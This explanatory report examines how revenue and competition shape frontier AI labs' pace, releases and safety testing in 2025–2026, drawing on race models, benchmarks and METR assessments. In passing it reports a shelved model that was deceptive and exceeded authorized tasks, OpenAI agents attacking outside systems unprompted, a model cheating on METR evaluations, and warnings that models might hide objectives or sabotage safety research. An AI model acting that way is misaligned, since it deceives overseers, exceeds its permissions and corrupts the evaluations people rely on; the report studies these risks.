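OpenAI was also struggling to raise money. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion, but by November 6 it had raised only about $11 billion and had to extend the deadline, 虎嗅 reports. So investors were hesitating before GPT-6.2 came out, though some may have known by then that sales had slowed.

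Anthropic's stock-market listing probably made OpenAI's position worse. The listing and a simultaneous private share sale raised nearly $120 billion for Anthropic. One investor in both companies told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the listing's biggest loser. Anthropic's revenue may have reduced OpenAI's funding, even as total investment in the two labs rose greatly.

Despite all this, OpenAI raised its forecast of cash use in 2026 by about $20 billion, to $45 billion, while raising its revenue forecast by only about $5 billion. Some of the money goes to projects such as its own chip and consumer devices, but research activity also grew during the first month of the stall. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at customer prices, 62% more than in September.

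Forlini cites a source who says OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If OpenAI can spend all of it, the money would last about three years at the $40 billion a year that the company forecasts for 2027.

No effect on training is visible yet, and one may be hard to identify when it comes. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its strongest models in September to do safety research, so a late model could result from the pause instead of weak sales. But the company's priorities did begin to change. In early December its president, Greg Brockman, told staff that it would stop treating the number of users as its most important measure and would favor projects that bring in revenue soon.

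Share prices reacted faster. On December 4, as news of the stall spread, Nvidia fell about 8% and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, fell 12%. Nvidia's fall is weak evidence of how investors viewed OpenAI, because Nvidia's chief executive had faced a difficult Senate hearing the day before. Oracle's debt is better evidence, since the company has borrowed heavily to fulfill a computing contract with OpenAI worth about $300 billion. The cost of insuring that debt against default and the yields on several Oracle bonds reached record highs. Anthropic's shares were roughly flat, which suggests that investors thought the problem was specific to OpenAI rather than a fall in demand for AI.

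### Anthropic's growth spurt

Anthropic had the opposite experience earlier in the year. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May. In April, it signed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave as a supplier. The SpaceX lease followed in May.

| | Anthropic, January–May 2026 | OpenAI, October–November 2026 |
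|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue | Rose from $9 billion to about $45 billion | Stayed near $50 billion |
| Demand for its models | More than it could serve | Weaker than it had planned for |
| Funding | Raised money at a valuation of about $965 billion | Cut its target from $30 billion to $20 billion |
| Computing and spending | Four large deals in about five weeks | Raised its forecast of cash use |

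Anthropic's sales jumped before it signed these deals, which fits the idea that revenue pays for scaling but doesn't prove it. Large contracts take months to negotiate, and lenders had committed much of the money for Anthropic's own data centers before the jump. The SpaceX lease is better evidence than the other deals because the chips were already running and Anthropic could start using them within weeks. But Anthropic needed some of that capacity to serve its customers, so the lease doesn't show how much computing power its research gained.

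The two cases also suggest that computing power responds faster when revenue rises than when it stalls or falls. A lab with booming sales can rent spare chips almost immediately if it pays enough, while a lab with flat sales may keep expanding for some time using cash from earlier funding rounds and contracts it signed years before.

Model quality complicates all these comparisons, because a strong model attracts both customers and investors. A cleaner test would need a lab that lost sales for a reason unrelated to its models, such as a court ruling barring it from a large market. With so few frontier labs, that may never happen. The labs are also not independent of each other, since Anthropic rents from SpaceX, Google invests in Anthropic, and OpenAI competes with Anthropic for investors.

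If OpenAI's sales stay flat, any effect will probably be clearest in how much computing it orders for 2028 and later, because the chips for its next models are mostly under contract already.

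## Whether competition for customers speeds up development

When Claude Opus 5.5 drew customers away from OpenAI in autumn 2026, OpenAI had a reason to hurry. A lab can hurry by releasing a finished model sooner, by testing it less, or by doing its research faster. Of these, only faster research directly brings more capable AI closer. Releasing a finished model earlier gets it to customers sooner, but the next model may not arrive any sooner.

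### A race for a single prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

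Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose *n* teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, and all choose the same safety level *s*. Each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival raises its expected payoff by *s* × *e*. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that formula gives more than 1.

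The table shows the probability of disaster from the formulas in the paper, with μ set to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes a disaster more likely, and more teams usually do too. It is also dangerous for teams to know their own or their rivals' skill, because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut safety to stay ahead. Extra teams lower the risk of disaster if skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill, because the winner is then more likely to be a skilled team that doesn't need to take risks.

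Some of this also applies to labs that sell products. They can save time by testing less, and they lose more from any delay when rivals are close. They also know a lot about each other, since test scores, prices and some market shares are public.

The model's assumption of a single winner does not fit competition for customers. OpenAI and Anthropic each sold at least $10 billion worth of AI in the third quarter of 2026, and a lab that loses customers with one AI model can win them back with the next. Losing a sale is also far less bad than a disaster, so enmity between ordinary sellers should be well below 1. The model doesn't include customers who might leave after a bad experience. It also doesn't include time, so it shows how rivalry reduces safety but not how many months sooner AI arrives.

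### A race with repeated sales

*To Regulate or Not*, a 2020 paper by the computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues, adds repeated sales to a model of a development race. Two developers split a market in every round, and the faster one gets the larger share. A developer that skips safety precautions saves money and moves faster, but may get caught and lose that round's sales to its rival. The first to complete enough rounds also wins a final prize, unless skipping precautions causes a disaster that wipes out everything it earned.

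A hypothetical example of this kind of race shows when customers can restrain a developer. The market is worth 100 per round, precautions cost 10, and an unsafe developer is one and a half times as fast as a safe one. Two safe developers earn 40 each. If one drops its precautions, it earns 60. But if customers catch it half the time and then buy only from its rival, it earns an average of 30, less than if it had stayed safe. Dropping precautions is profitable only if the chance of getting caught is below one in three.

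Suppose there is also a final prize. A safe developer reaches it after 12 rounds, while an unsafe one reaches it after 8 but runs a 10% risk of disaster. Two safe developers would split the prize. If customers catch unsafe developers half the time, staying safe earns 480 plus half the prize. Dropping precautions earns 240 plus the whole prize, with the total reduced by 10% for the risk. Once the prize exceeds 660, which is less than seven rounds of revenue from the whole market, the developer drops precautions even though customers may catch it.

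Customers can make labs careful if they notice carelessness and the labs care mainly about sales. Customers have much less influence over a lab that expects AGI to be worth many years of sales.

### Hurried releases and shorter tests

Google's response to ChatGPT is the clearest case of competition leading to an earlier release. Three weeks after ChatGPT came out, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". A month later, the newspaper described internal plans for more than 20 new products and a "green lane" to speed up their reviews. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. Google had shown LaMDA, the language model behind Bard, in 2021, so ChatGPT seems to have changed the company's willingness to release a chatbot more than its ability to build one.

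Bloomberg reported that an employee who tested Bard had asked Google not to launch it, and that the company's AI governance lead had overruled a risk assessment that found it wasn't ready. The launch dates are public, and the evidence for lighter review is also fairly good, because two news organizations separately obtained leaked accounts of the reviews. It is much harder to tell whether Google's research also got faster. Google merged its two main AI research groups in April 2023, which may have helped eventually but must have disrupted work at first.

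The most detailed reports of shortened testing concern OpenAI. According to The Washington Post, staff had about a week to complete the main safety tests on GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch was stressful. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers sometimes had only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Its sources blamed competition, while OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both explanations may be right. But one person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. A quick automated test could miss such abilities.

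Most of these sources are anonymous. OpenAI provided firmer evidence that April, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its safety testing. It wrote that it might adjust its requirements, in effect relaxing them, if another lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to make it only if the overall risk of severe harm did not meaningfully increase.

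OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, according to The Information and The Wall Street Journal. He told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and to delay work on advertising and on AI agents for shopping and health. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and the Journal reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve it. These accounts rely mostly on leaks, but they are decent evidence that competition for users brought the release forward.

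It is weak evidence of faster research, because making a chatbot quicker and more dependable can take people away from work on the next generation of models. OpenAI seems to have made a similar trade-off a few months earlier, when it chose a smaller training run for GPT-5.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. It replaced the promise with a roadmap of nonbinding goals, regular risk reports and outside review in certain cases. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The evidence that competition was the motive is better than in any of the earlier cases, because the change is public and a senior executive explained it on the record. But the case shows something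 narrower, since it involved a promise to stop in future rather than a release or a test, and nothing indicates that Anthropic was about to have to stop.

Anthropic also raised $30 billion that month, at a $380 billion valuation, but that doesn't show that investors asked for the change. According to The State of AI, Coxon, an employee who later left Anthropic, told The Wall Street Journal that the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. The newsletter Memorandum called Anthropic's reasoning coherent but said that participants in every arms race have used it.

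### Models that labs held back

Labs have also held models back despite the competition. Reuters reported on September 28, 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorized.

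OpenAI gave up the release of GPT-6.1 at a bad time, since its annualized revenue stopped growing that autumn. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17, between 17 and 47 days after customers would have received GPT-6.1. But OpenAI may not have sacrificed profit for safety. A coding agent that deceives its user and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and releasing it might have driven away even more customers.

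Anthropic's delay is a more direct test because it came before there was any model to sell. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported on November 30 that the company was delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (reprinted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

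Anthropic's six-week delay of one large training run will probably slow AI progress by much less than six weeks, because its staff and AI agents can keep looking for better methods in the meantime. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but even if the true figure were three times as high, Anthropic would lose less than ten days.

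The delay also has little effect on customers, since they can keep using the current models. Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its stock-market listing, when it was under little pressure to raise more money. A lab that was losing customers and running short of cash would find a six-week delay much harder to accept.

### Do customers reward reliability?

Customers and investors sometimes punish a hurried product. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after Bard gave a wrong answer in an advertisement. New releases don't automatically win customers either. Mowshowitz attributed Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to the quality of its models, noting that people had disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 while OpenAI's Astra had impressed them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 was also poorly received.

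Competition for customers gives labs a reason to fix faults that customers notice, but much less reason to delay a release. Business customers can move to a competitor's model within days, so a lab can lose revenue by releasing a bad model or by releasing one late. A lab can correct a flawed model after release, but customers who have rebuilt their software around another model may not come back.

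Customers also care mostly about harm to themselves. A company may stop paying for a model that deletes its files, but most customers lose nothing if that model helps a stranger attack a hospital. Lawsuits can make a lab pay for some of that harm, but no more than the lab owns. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic told investors that any single insurer, and perhaps even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Customers and courts therefore give labs the weakest incentive to prevent the worst outcomes.

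A lab can also lose sales by being more cautious than a buyer wants. Anthropic would not agree to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic warned in its filing that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. The dispute was about how customers may use a model, not when a lab should release it.

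Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that responsible behavior can spread through the market in a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. His evidence is his own experience, which is stronger for employees than for customers. That may be because a lab has only a few thousand important employees, many of whom understand AI risk, while most of its customers just want a working product.

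### What Anthropic told investors

In its stock-market filing, Anthropic wrote that its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including safety research. It warned that misaligned models could undermine that work or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later models. It also said it might become less able to measure alignment because its models were getting better at concealing their objectives. By relying on AI to do research faster, Anthropic may therefore weaken its ability to check whether that AI is safe.

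Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as making the automation of AI development the core of its business plan. Anthropic calls this "closing the loop" and says it could lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve it. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but won't slow down unless the whole industry does.

Companies list many risks in a filing partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings don't show how likely Anthropic thinks each outcome is. But The State of AI notes that a company is legally liable for what it tells investors, which makes these statements more reliable than a chief executive's essay. They are the best evidence that competition speeds up research as well as releases. They show what Anthropic believes it must do, but not how much sooner it will succeed because of its rivals.

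Five weeks after the filing, Anthropic delayed its training run without waiting for anyone else. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, this hardly contradicts the filing, because the step Anthropic took alone slowed it by only a few days. It left steps that would slow it by months for the whole industry to take.

Anthropic had already expressed reluctance to act alone in a June 2026 paper. It wrote that slowing AI would probably be good if it were possible, but that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically", as quoted in Wealth Professional's *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO*. The following month, employees of several labs wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 people have signed, that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government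 to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

### Slowing everyone at once

Slowing down hurts a lab much less when a rule binds every lab, because no lab loses customers to another for obeying it. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams might agree to be safer than competition would otherwise allow.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed a plan of this kind in September. He had become convinced that a slowdown was necessary because AI had been helping to build its successors much faster since about that summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being told to. He wanted labs to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, labs in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek a wider agreement that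 included authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed the call, but policymakers' reactions were mixed.

His November essay outlined legislation based on the plan. Labs would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the lab. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A lab that trained a much more capable model would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

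In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate the effect of such waits. The table combines their results with Lifland's. All the figures apply only if labs wait after every new model throughout the takeoff.

| Milestone | Delay from 14-day waits | Delay from longer waits | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
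| AI fully automates AI research | about 2 weeks | about 2 months (60–90 days) | Lifland |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) | Lifland |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) | Gould and Bostock |

The total delay can exceed a single wait because each late AI model also delays the next one. It does not grow much further because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The estimates agree reasonably well, but they all rely on the same underlying model, so an error in it could affect all of them.

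Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. None of the waiting periods is nearly that long. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85. Lifland supports the evaluators and considers waiting periods promising, but wants longer ones. He would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years.

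Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes the race to the top. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has more influence when it leads, and that its lead speeds up the whole field. Other labs then copy its pace as well as its safety practices. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad bargain if even Anthropic's practices are inadequate, especially since Amodei also says a lab can influence others from second place. This seems right unless leading causes far more practices to spread, and Amodei provides no measurement of that effect.

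David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's legislative plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. The charge is plausible for mandatory tests and licensed evaluators, which a lab with $10 billion of quarterly revenue can afford far more easily than a start-up can. It is less plausible for the waiting period, which would hold back whichever lab had just built the most capable model and give its competitors time to catch up. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and thinks labs should stay liable for harm even if they comply with federal rules. A company writing rules purely for its own benefit would probably ask for the opposite on both points.

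The antitrust objection is harder to avoid if labs act without a law. Competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly are restricting competition, even if their reasons are good. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had already written that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said safety work didn't have to wait for a waiver. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

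Legislation would largely solve this problem, because a lab that obeys a law has not made a deal with its competitors, but it would not solve the problem of foreign labs. In the race model, risk also rises when labs know how capable their rivals are, so evaluators would need to confirm that a lab is being careful without revealing how far ahead it is.

### Customers, countries and founders

Labs would still have reasons to race without customers. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and puts the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most. National rivalry can explain fast research, but not why Google rushed out a chatbot or why OpenAI delayed its advertising to improve ChatGPT. A government that wanted the strongest AI for itself might prefer labs to keep their best models secret.

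Founders' aims can have the same effect as national rivalry. OpenAI had no product when it decided to scale up faster, and Safe Superintelligence has raised billions of dollars without planning to sell one soon. Removing customers would therefore probably slow releases more than it would weaken the ambition behind the research, though research would still slow if the labs could no longer afford as many chips.

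Anthropic's founders have unusual freedom to decide what the company does. Anthropic has a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit, and a trust with no financial stake in Anthropic can choose most of the company's directors. The founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders therefore can't simply order Anthropic to release models sooner. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term.

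However, voting control does not provide money for computing power, and Anthropic must pay for much of its cloud capacity even if it doesn't use it. A short delay before training costs it little, but during a long one it would keep paying for chips while competitors took the customers whose revenue was supposed to cover that expense.

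## How gradual and visible capability gains have been

A lab's progress can be gradual without being visible to customers, because they learn what a model can do only after the lab releases it and notice only some of its faults.

*Jump size* is how far a new model exceeds what the earlier trend predicted for its release date. *Release lag*, as before, is how long a lab has a model before the public can use it. *Detection* is whether outsiders find a dangerous ability or fault before it can do serious harm. If a lab improves steadily but releases a model only every two years, the public sees a large jump with each release even though the lab's own progress has none. Even if a lab released every model immediately, outsiders could still miss a dangerous ability or fault if the models behaved well in everything customers happened to ask of them.

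### Steps on the long-running measures

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, and only the difference between two scores is meaningful. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. The table compares some record-setting models, each with the previous record holder. The first row uses the 6-point trend, and the others use the 14-point trend.

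| New leader | Points gained | Months since the previous leader | Months the trend would have needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 6.6 | 2.8 | 13 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | about 8 | about 2 | about 7 |

Capabilities jumped when reasoning models arrived, with more than a year of progress in under three months. Labs then stayed close to the new trend, and from the start of 2025 to June 2026 no new leader gained more than 3.2 points.

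Capabilities may have jumped again in November 2026. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index, and the website Globaia lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. Some of the difference may come from Epoch recalculating the whole index as it adds models. GPT-4's score, for example, fell from 126 to 122 between two versions of the index. Part of the rise may also have come from models released between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2.

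Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the earlier change more formally. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and checked how well each predicted later results. On three measures, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Labs had not concentrated on that kind of task. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and labs can easily train models, so progress elsewhere may have been slower.

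METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to the AI's success rate as tasks get longer. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

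| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version, April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

Opus 4.6 looks like a jump at 50% reliability, since it doubled GPT-5.2's time horizon in two months, but at 80% it hardly improved. Mythos Preview made a modest gain at 50% and doubled the previous best at 80%. These estimates are very uncertain. The range for Opus 4.6 at 50% runs from 5 to 61 hours.

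METR's measure is of little use for tracking capability gains in the second half of 2026. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR considers results above that length unreliable. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated in some runs, so its estimated horizon depended on how METR scored them. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures reliable.

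### How steady progress produces a sudden rise

Scores on some individual tests rose from near zero to 70% or higher within about a year. When ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, launched in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, though Epoch revised the questions in between.

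Epoch's statistical model of test scores explains how this can happen without a jump in ability. The chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>)

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If ability rises steadily, the odds of a correct answer multiply by the same factor in every period. In an invented test where all questions are equally hard and the odds grow fivefold each quarter, scores change like this:

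| Quarter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of a correct answer | 1:125 | 1:25 | 1:5 | 1:1 | 5:1 | 25:1 | 125:1 |
| Score | 1% | 4% | 17% | 50% | 83% | 96% | 99% |

Two-thirds of the rise happens in the middle two quarters. Someone who looked only at the score would see almost no progress, then a breakthrough, then stagnation.

Tasks with many steps have a similar effect. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 20-step task about 1% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time.

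FrontierMath fits this explanation fairly well, because the odds implied by its scores grew a little more than fourfold each quarter. On ARC-AGI-3 they grew at least ninefold, so steady general progress probably doesn't explain all of that rise. Labs may have learned how to prepare models for this unusual kind of test. The software that connects a model to the test also affects scores. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that changing it raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 63% to 99%.

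GPT-6 Astra improved much less on broad measures than on its best individual benchmarks. It led the Epoch index by two points. It scored 61.2 on another composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 60.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

But an index that averages dozens of tests can rise smoothly even when a dangerous ability jumps, so it can't show when a model will cross a safety threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether AI can turn known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model also crossed OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the level that calls for its strongest safeguards.

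### The wave of solved mathematics problems

The mathematical results of 2026 seem less gradual. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis published on LessWrong in December, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as solved in the previous six months, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a full year was four. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous problem of all.

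Part of the explanation may be that mathematicians have already solved most of the problems within their reach, so many of the remaining ones are just beyond it. While AI is weaker than the best mathematicians, its progress shows up only on problems with known answers. Once it is slightly stronger, it can solve many open problems in quick succession. Labs can also run a model on hundreds of problems at once, while a mathematician may spend years on one.

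There was some warning before AI's largest results in mathematics. FrontierMath scores had been rising for more than a year, and mathematicians were using AI more. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In August, 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. These trends showed that AI was getting better at mathematics, but not that a third of the best-known problems would be solved within six months.

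Software security may follow the same pattern. The flaws that remain in important programs are largely the ones human experts have missed, so AI that is slightly better than those experts could find many at once. Epoch AI reported signs of this in July 2026, after the number of disclosed flaws rose sharply following Claude Mythos.

Sales explain little of AI's gains in mathematics. Mathematicians are a tiny market, and labs improve models at mathematics largely because computers can check many of the answers. Product revenue helped pay for the computing power, but so did money from investors.

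### How long labs keep models to themselves

Sales give a lab a strong reason to release quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 just over three months after GPT-5, so delaying GPT-5 by a month could have shortened the time it was sold as OpenAI's newest model by roughly a third. A lab also wants to release before it loses customers to a competitor.

The risk of misuse, however, gives companies a reason to hold some capabilities back. Anthropic offers its strongest models in two versions. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.1, but Claude Mythos 5.1, which has fewer safeguards, is available only through programs for approved cybersecurity and life-sciences users, according to *Claude Fable and Mythos trim the verbiage*. The release lag therefore depends on the capability. Ordinary customers get the model's writing and programming skills immediately but may never get its full hacking skills. OpenAI staged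 access to GPT-6 Astra over a shorter period, giving it to selected organizations first and to paying ChatGPT users over the following days.

Scarce computing power can delay a release too. A large model needs more chips than a small one to answer each request, and during a shortage like the one in spring 2026, a lab may not have enough to serve everyone who would pay.

The third reason for delay, usefulness inside the lab, may become the most important. If a new model helps a lab with much of its work, the lab benefits from it before selling anything. Globaia reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal research platform. Anthropic divided the work of building its models into 378 kinds of task. Claude led 1% of them in March and 26% by August, meaning that it did most of the work and a person approved the result.

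In a report covering mid-February to mid-March 2026, METR estimated how far the labs' internal models were ahead of public ones. According to Metavert's summary, the best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours. METR judged that internal models probably had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 to 4 hours. If the horizon doubles every 129 days, internal models were at least two months ahead on the 50% measure and four to six months ahead on the 80% measure.

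The same lag hides a larger lead when progress is faster. At 14 index points a year, a four-month lag hides a lead of about 5 points. If the pace doubled, it would hide more than 9.

Outsiders sometimes learn of an ability before they can use the model that has it. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question in mathematics. An unreleased Anthropic model found the argument, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. Outsiders could check the proof but could not test the model's other abilities.

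In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, warned that this kind of secrecy could let a lab use its best model to automate research and build a much stronger one without the scrutiny that comes with a public release. A model with hidden aims might gain influence over the research, or a few people at the lab might gain power that nobody outside could check. Apollo recommended that labs apply safety policies to internal use and tell governments more about it. Product revenue offers little protection against these risks, because customers can't report on a model they have never used.

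### What outsiders learned about Anthropic's acceleration

METR got an unusually close look at Anthropic's internal progress over 11 weeks between August and October 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's researchers studied staffing data, computing data and internal test results, including those for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively estimated that AI assistance explained about 80% of the speedup in October 2026, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

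The main measurement was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Globaia reports that scores rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. The ratio is 1.9 (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), but it falls to 1.4 if other labs' models are included. METR suggested that Anthropic may have been behind in 2025 and partly caught up, which would make 1.4 closer to the truth, or that other labs may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these tests, which would make 1.4 too low. METR's figure was higher than one Anthropic had published, mainly because it included newer, unreleased models, so the acceleration would have looked smaller from public data alone.

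Doubling overall progress would also imply a much larger increase in researchers' output. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates that increase in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from larger training runs and better algorithms. If each supplied half of the earlier pace and training runs kept growing at the same rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3. Researchers also need computing power to test ideas, and if labor and computing power matter equally, researchers' output must rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. New ideas also get harder to find as easy ones run out, so she suggests roughly 10 times today. Anthropic staff informally report about 12, but people judge their own productivity poorly.

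Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Competition for customers may thus push a lab to release models but also give it a reason to hide how it made them.

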